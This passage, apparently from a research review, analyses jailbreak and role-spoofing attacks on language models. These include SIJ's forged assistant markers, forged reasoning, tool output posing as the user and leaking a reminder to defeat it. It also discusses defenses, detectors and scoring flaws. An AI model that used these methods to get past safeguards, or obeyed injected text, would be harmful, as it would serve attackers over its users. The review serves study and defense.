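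The ChatBug results on Vicuna showed a similar gap between success rates measured by refusal phrases and by a judge model. This kind of scoring error is especially likely with small models. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on small language models, reports that the models sometimes gave replies unrelated to the prompt, which noticeably inflated the success rate under rule-based matching. The researchers therefore switched to a judge model, Llama Guard 3. On Llama 3.1, a reply cut short by SIJ's formatting rule could likewise contain neither a refusal phrase nor a useful answer.

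SIJ's main results on the open models are less exposed to this problem than its results on the commercial ones, because GPT-4o-mini judged the content of the replies. But a judge with a loose standard can also be too generous, and Nguyen and colleagues' results don't provide a correction factor for SIJ. They never checked their judge against independent human labels, and they ran each experiment only once. Their classifier trained on human preferences sometimes recorded more successes than the rubric and sometimes fewer. For DeepInception, for example, it recorded none, while the rubric recorded 37.3%. Their results do give good reason to doubt small differences between attacks.

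SIJ+ chooses the most harmful of six outputs, which also selects for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of six harmless replies is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. The judge's real error rate is unknown, so this example shows only that the bias raises the measured success rate, not by how much. A fair comparison would allow every rival attack six outputs as well.

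The number of attempts allowed can change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave DeepInception one reply per request and compared it with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. They then allowed DeepInception five replies and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Because the second comparison also changed how the rewriting attack searched, the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

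Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object more generally to comparing a new jailbreak with one configuration of each older attack, because success rates vary substantially with settings such as the prompt template and the number of conversation rounds. They propose that researchers also report how sensitive an attack is to its settings and how many requests its variants cover together. SIJ's headline rate already combines up to seven variants, so it is closer to this combined coverage than to the success rate of any one prompt. Breaking the rate down by round would show whether a typical SIJ prompt works or whether the attack depends on finding the right setting for each request.

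### What the models did without an attack

Zhao and colleagues report that, with no attack, 87.12% of Mistral's replies to AdvBench contained no listed refusal phrase. That is 453 of the 520 requests, which leaves only 67 for a jailbreak to add by this measure. Either Mistral answered most of the harmful requests when asked plainly, or it declined them in words that the list didn't include. Under both explanations, a high SIJ score on Mistral is weak evidence that the attack overcame its refusals.

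*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains tests for AI systems, deals with this by measuring each model twice. It first calculates the share of unsafe replies to unmodified requests:

$$BUR = \frac{N_{\text{violating, baseline}}}{N_{\text{evaluated, baseline}}}$$

It then calculates the same share under attack and compares the two. A 95% rate under attack shows much less about the attack if the model starts at 87% than if it starts at zero. Llama 2, which starts near zero, is therefore again more informative than Mistral. Nguyen and colleagues would add that the baseline needs as many attempts as the attack, which for SIJ means up to seven.

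The larger AdvBench sample also adds less evidence than its size suggests, because many of its 520 requests are slight variations of one another and so aren't independent tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a subset of 50 that earlier researchers had chosen to remove duplicates.

All ten models in the SIJ experiments date from early 2025 or before, and the five open ones were small even then, so the scores describe an older generation of chatbots. No independent replication of SIJ appears to have been published. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language-model applications, lists SIJ in its vulnerability database based on the original paper and says it does not claim to have reproduced the results independently. Repeating the experiment with matched baselines and a stricter judge would take little time, since SIJ needs only about eleven seconds per prompt on Llama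 2.

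## Does the authors' defense work, and do newer models still mistake who wrote what?

Zhao and colleagues tested SIJ against four existing defenses on 50 AdvBench requests. ICD (in-context defense) shows the model examples of refusals before the user's request. SafeDecoding shifts next-token probabilities away from unsafe replies. RA-LLM makes several copies of the message, deletes random parts of each, and rejects the request if the model refuses too many of them. Self-Reminder adds sentences asking the model to answer responsibly, both in the system prompt and after the user's message. The table gives the attack's success rates, measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases.

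| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ICD | 100% | 88% | 76% | 100% | 92% |
| SafeDecoding | 100% | 68% | 18% | 100% | 78% |
| RA-LLM | 86% | 55% | 35% | 100% | 43% |
| Self-Reminder | 72% | 0% | 4% | 98% | 10% |

Three of the RA-LLM figures (55%, 35% and 43%) can't come from a single run of 50 requests, so that row probably comes from a different sample or from averaged runs.

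Self-Reminder is the simplest of the four defenses and worked best on every model. On Llama 2 it stopped the attack completely and cut the average harmful score from 4.88 to 1.00, the lowest possible. It did almost nothing for Mistral, which answered most harmful requests even without an attack, because a reminder can only prompt a model to use the safety training it already has. Zhao and colleagues list SIJ's weakness against defenses as a limitation of their work.

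### The leaked reminder and the random string

They object to Self-Reminder because its wording never changes. A user can get the model to repeat the text that follows the user's message, then write a new SIJ prompt that takes the reminder into account. The new prompt makes the reminder an expected part of the pattern, just as the original attack does with the real assistant marker. With the reminder leaked, SIJ succeeded 86% of the time on Llama 2 and 94% on Llama 3.1. The replies were milder than those from the undefended models, with average harmful scores of 2.76 and 3.32, compared with 4.88 and 4.42.

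Self-Reminder-Key, the defense that Zhao and colleagues propose, adds five random tokens after the reminder. If $T_{es}$ and $T_{eu}$ are the reminders in the system prompt and after the user's message, and $r_1, \ldots, r_5$ are the random tokens, the model receives

$$T_s + T_{es} + T_{up} + T_u + T_{eu} + r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_5 + T_{ap}$$

The defender's software draws new tokens for each round of dialogue, so a string that leaks in one round is useless in the next. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows

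$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

different strings. An attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right one, and without it the forged pattern no longer matches what comes before the real marker.

The next table gives the success rate and the harmful score for each model.

| Model | Plain request, no attack | SIJ with leaked reminder | SIJ against Self-Reminder-Key |
|---|---|---|---|
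| Vicuna | 2% / 1.34 | 100% / 3.72 | 100% / 3.96 |
| Llama 2 | 0% / 1.00 | 86% / 2.76 | 0% / 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8% / 1.32 | 94% / 3.32 | 2% / 1.08 |
| Mistral | 88% / 3.38 | 100% / 4.04 | 100% / 3.90 |
| DeepSeek | 16% / 1.48 | 92% / 3.98 | 92% / 3.86 |

The defense works on the two Llama models and fails on the other three. It fails on Mistral because Mistral rarely refuses anything. Vicuna and DeepSeek refuse most plain requests, but SIJ doesn't need the pattern that the defense's random string disrupts to make them comply. In the ablation, SIJ succeeded every time on both models even without the formatting rule and the copied marker before the opening. Without the affirmative opening, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 90% on DeepSeek.

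Disrupting the pattern doesn't fully explain the defense's success on the Llama models either. SIJ still had a success rate of 72% on Llama 2 and 94% on Llama 3.1 without the rule and the copied marker, but only 0% and 2% against Self-Reminder-Key. The ordinary reminder held SIJ close to those low rates before it leaked. Most likely, the reminder produces the refusals and the random string stops the attacker from neutralizing the reminder. Testing the random string without the reminder would show whether that is right.

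On Vicuna and DeepSeek, the attack succeeds more often against Self-Reminder-Key than against the ordinary reminder in the first table (72% and 10%). The rates against Self-Reminder-Key are the same as those with the leaked reminder, which suggests that the attacker knew the reminder in this test too. If so, the random string gave these two models no protection.

Zhao and colleagues designed the defense to counter SIJ only, and they don't report an attack that adapts to the random tokens as SIJ adapted to the reminder. They also report only success rates and harmful scores, so the defense's effect on ordinary answers is unknown. When Jiang and colleagues added an ordinary reminder to Vicuna's system prompt, the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.28 to 6.07. Adding five meaningless tokens after every message might lower it further.

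### Training on the attack

Jiang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means fine-tuning a model on examples of an attack paired with safe replies. They built these examples from their two ChatBug attacks, trained Vicuna on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives attack success rates, measured first by refusal matching and then by the moderator model.

| Defense on Vicuna | Overflow, fixed opening | Overflow, tailored opening | Mismatch, no markers | MT-Bench |
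|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% / 89.4% | 90.4% / 88.5% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 78.8% / 63.3% | 70.4% / 86.2% | 23.3% / 16.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 96.2% / 90.0% | 56.3% / 83.7% | 75.4% / 55.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 26.3% / 23.1% | 5.1% / 30.8% | 1.3% / 2.6% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 1.9% / 1.9% | 5.8% / 6.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.02 |

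Twenty passes through the training data nearly eliminated both attacks. Jiang and colleagues call the drop to 6.02 a significant loss of quality, equivalent to falling from about the level of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version to below that of its 7-billion-parameter version. But the reminder reduced quality almost as much and left most overflow attacks working, and SafeDecoding reduced it more. These results are for one small model in 2024, so they provide little evidence of how much such training would reduce quality today. The test prompts also came from the same two attacks as the training prompts, so a model that passes may have learned to recognize those formats without learning to tell who wrote what.

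### Reserved tokens and near copies

If the software keeps reserved tokens out of a user's text, a model could identify the speaker from the real markers alone. When Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, some requests containing special tokens ended in a warning, which made them suspect a filter, a cruder form of this protection. With an exact copy of the marker from Microsoft's documentation, SIJ succeeded 10% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 28% for plain requests, and never on GPT-4o-mini. With a slightly altered copy, it succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 82% on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4, which showed no sign of filtering, it succeeded 70% of the time with either copy. A filter that looks for exact text can therefore block a forged marker while the model behind it still responds to an altered one.

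More recent work shows that a user's text can pass for the model's own without any marker. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, in a section with its own role tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the researchers had another model write fake reasoning that imitated the target's style and argued for complying, then added it to a harmful request in the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the success rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models.

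The style of the forged reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When a model rephrased the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers also applied their role probes to a conversation about gardening placed entirely inside user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave the passages that read like reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being the user's text.

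In this attack, as in SIJ, the user poses as the model. But it forges private reasoning, while SIJ forges the start of the visible reply and relies more on a short promise to answer than on a distinctive style. The six models are newer than most of SIJ's targets, but none is from 2026.

### Tool output that poses as the user

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested forged markers on more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Role spoofing means making a model attribute text to a speaker who did not write it. In these experiments, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page, is disguised as the user's, whereas in SIJ the user's text is disguised as the assistant's. The attack makes the model carry out a stranger's instructions, and the researchers weren't trying to overcome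 refusals.

The forged markers were plain-text imitations, which the software split into ordinary tokens. In a simple test with 24 tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat, the model had to call one tool for information and another to act on it. The researchers planted a second task in the first tool's output and counted the attack as successful if the model did that task. They drew both tasks from the same pool so that a model couldn't resist simply by finding the planted task suspicious. Without an attack, every model chose the correct action more than 95% of the time.

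They also used AgentDojo, an existing test environment whose planted tasks include obviously malicious ones. A model might refuse such a task whoever asked for it, so they measured how often it obeyed the real user as well. If $p_{\text{tool}}$ is the rate at which the model performs a task planted in tool output, and $p_{\text{user}}$ is the rate when the user makes the same request, they report

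$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{tool}}}{p_{\text{user}}}$$

A ratio near 100% means that the model obeyed the impostor about as often as the user.

| Model | Success in the simple test | Ratio in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 103.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 96.3% |

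Only Gemini 3.1 Pro noticeably resisted in the simple test, but it had one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo. For Opus 5, the excess over 100% is within the margin of error.

The attacker had an advantage in these tests because the software passed on quotation marks and line breaks unchanged, whereas AgentDojo normally escapes them. With AgentDojo's standard output format, the attack still achieved a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4 but did not succeed on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks in the attack, the ratios were 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5. A tool's output format can therefore greatly affect whether the attack works, but escaping characters isn't a reliable defense.

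Like Edelman and colleagues, *ChatInject* (2025) found that imitated role markers can give injected text authority. Edelman and colleagues also cite a study of four open model families by Zhan and colleagues, which found forged markers less effective when they didn't contain real special tokens. Reserved tokens may therefore reduce the danger without removing it.

### Content, structure and a missing lesson

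A model can infer who wrote a message from its content, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools. It can also use structure, meaning the markers and role names around the text. Edelman and colleagues tested these cues separately by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. In one version, several real messages appeared inside a single message, so their content pointed to the wrong speaker. In the other, imitation markers surrounded random web text that gave no clue to the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by content but failed on the imitation markers. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content than by structure. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* puts more weight on style, but these results suggest that the balance differs between models. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so the balance may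 depend on that too.

To show that a model could get this right, Edelman and colleagues designed a tiny one by hand, with two layers. It scores each position $j$ in the conversation and reads the speaker's role at the position with the highest score. Leaving out a term that its structural rules don't use, the score is

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\left(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\right)$$

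Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the role word for the user or the tool, and 0 otherwise. The term $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if a real marker comes just before the token, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is close to 1 if an imitation does. The small number $\kappa$ raises the scores of later positions slightly, and $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh this effect. A role word after a real marker therefore scores about $2\beta$, while the same word in ordinary text scores about $\beta$.

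The parameter $\eta$ sets how much weight the model gives to imitation role markers. At $\eta = 0$ the model ignores them and always finds the true role, while at $\eta = 1$ it takes the role from the latest marker, whether real or forged. When a conversation contains no imitation markers, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero and both models behave identically, so training on ordinary conversations does not favor the safe rule over the unsafe one.

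The researchers saw a similar problem when they trained small models on artificial conversations. After ordinary training the models relied on content, and further training against misleading content made them rely on markers, including forged ones. Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on one kind of attack at a time. The table shows how often each version identified the speaker correctly on attacks it hadn't seen in training.

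| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version handled the kind of attack it had trained on perfectly, but improved little on the other kind. This is a reason for caution about the ChatBug training results, because those tests used the same kinds of attack as the training. Training on both kinds might work better. Edelman and colleagues accept that such training may eliminate the attacks they studied, but they doubt that adding more examples would guarantee a reliable rule.

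### Comparing the model's reading with the record

The software that runs a model tracks who wrote each part of the conversation. Edelman and colleagues use this in a detector that compares each passage's true role with the role the model appears to assign to it. Asking the model about a passage worked until the injected text included an instruction to answer falsely. Detection then fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

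Their detector instead uses linear probes to estimate whether each token belongs to tool output. If any token in a tool's message looks enough like text from another source, the detector flags the message. The researchers trained the probes on conversations filled with random tokens, so the probes could learn roles only from the structure around the text. In tests on Gemma and Qwen, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks that had worked on the model at least once in eight tries, with no false alarms on the test data. The instruction to answer falsely didn't affect the probes.

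A version of this detector for SIJ would look for passages in the user's message that the model represents as the assistant's. Edelman and colleagues' probes group user and assistant text together, so they would need retraining to separate the two, and nobody appears to have tested such a detector on SIJ. It would also miss cases where the model represents the false start as the user's text but complies anyway, since there would be no mismatch to detect.

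Other proposals build authorship into the model. Some add a role signal to every token, and another processes each role's text in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs have improved resistance to prompt injection, but their inventors didn't test them against forged special tokens.

### Closing the reply field

Some providers have blocked a more direct method, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply through the programming interface. Jiang and colleagues could do this with Claude and Gemini in 2024. When they used openings from an uncensored model, the method succeeded on 48.1% of requests to Claude 3 Opus and 91.0% of those to Gemini Pro, as judged by the moderator model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support this kind of prefilling. Anthropic also blocks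 it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and according to its migration guide for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, trying it on those models returns an error.

The restriction prevents message overflow through those interfaces, but it doesn't stop SIJ, which never touches the reply field.
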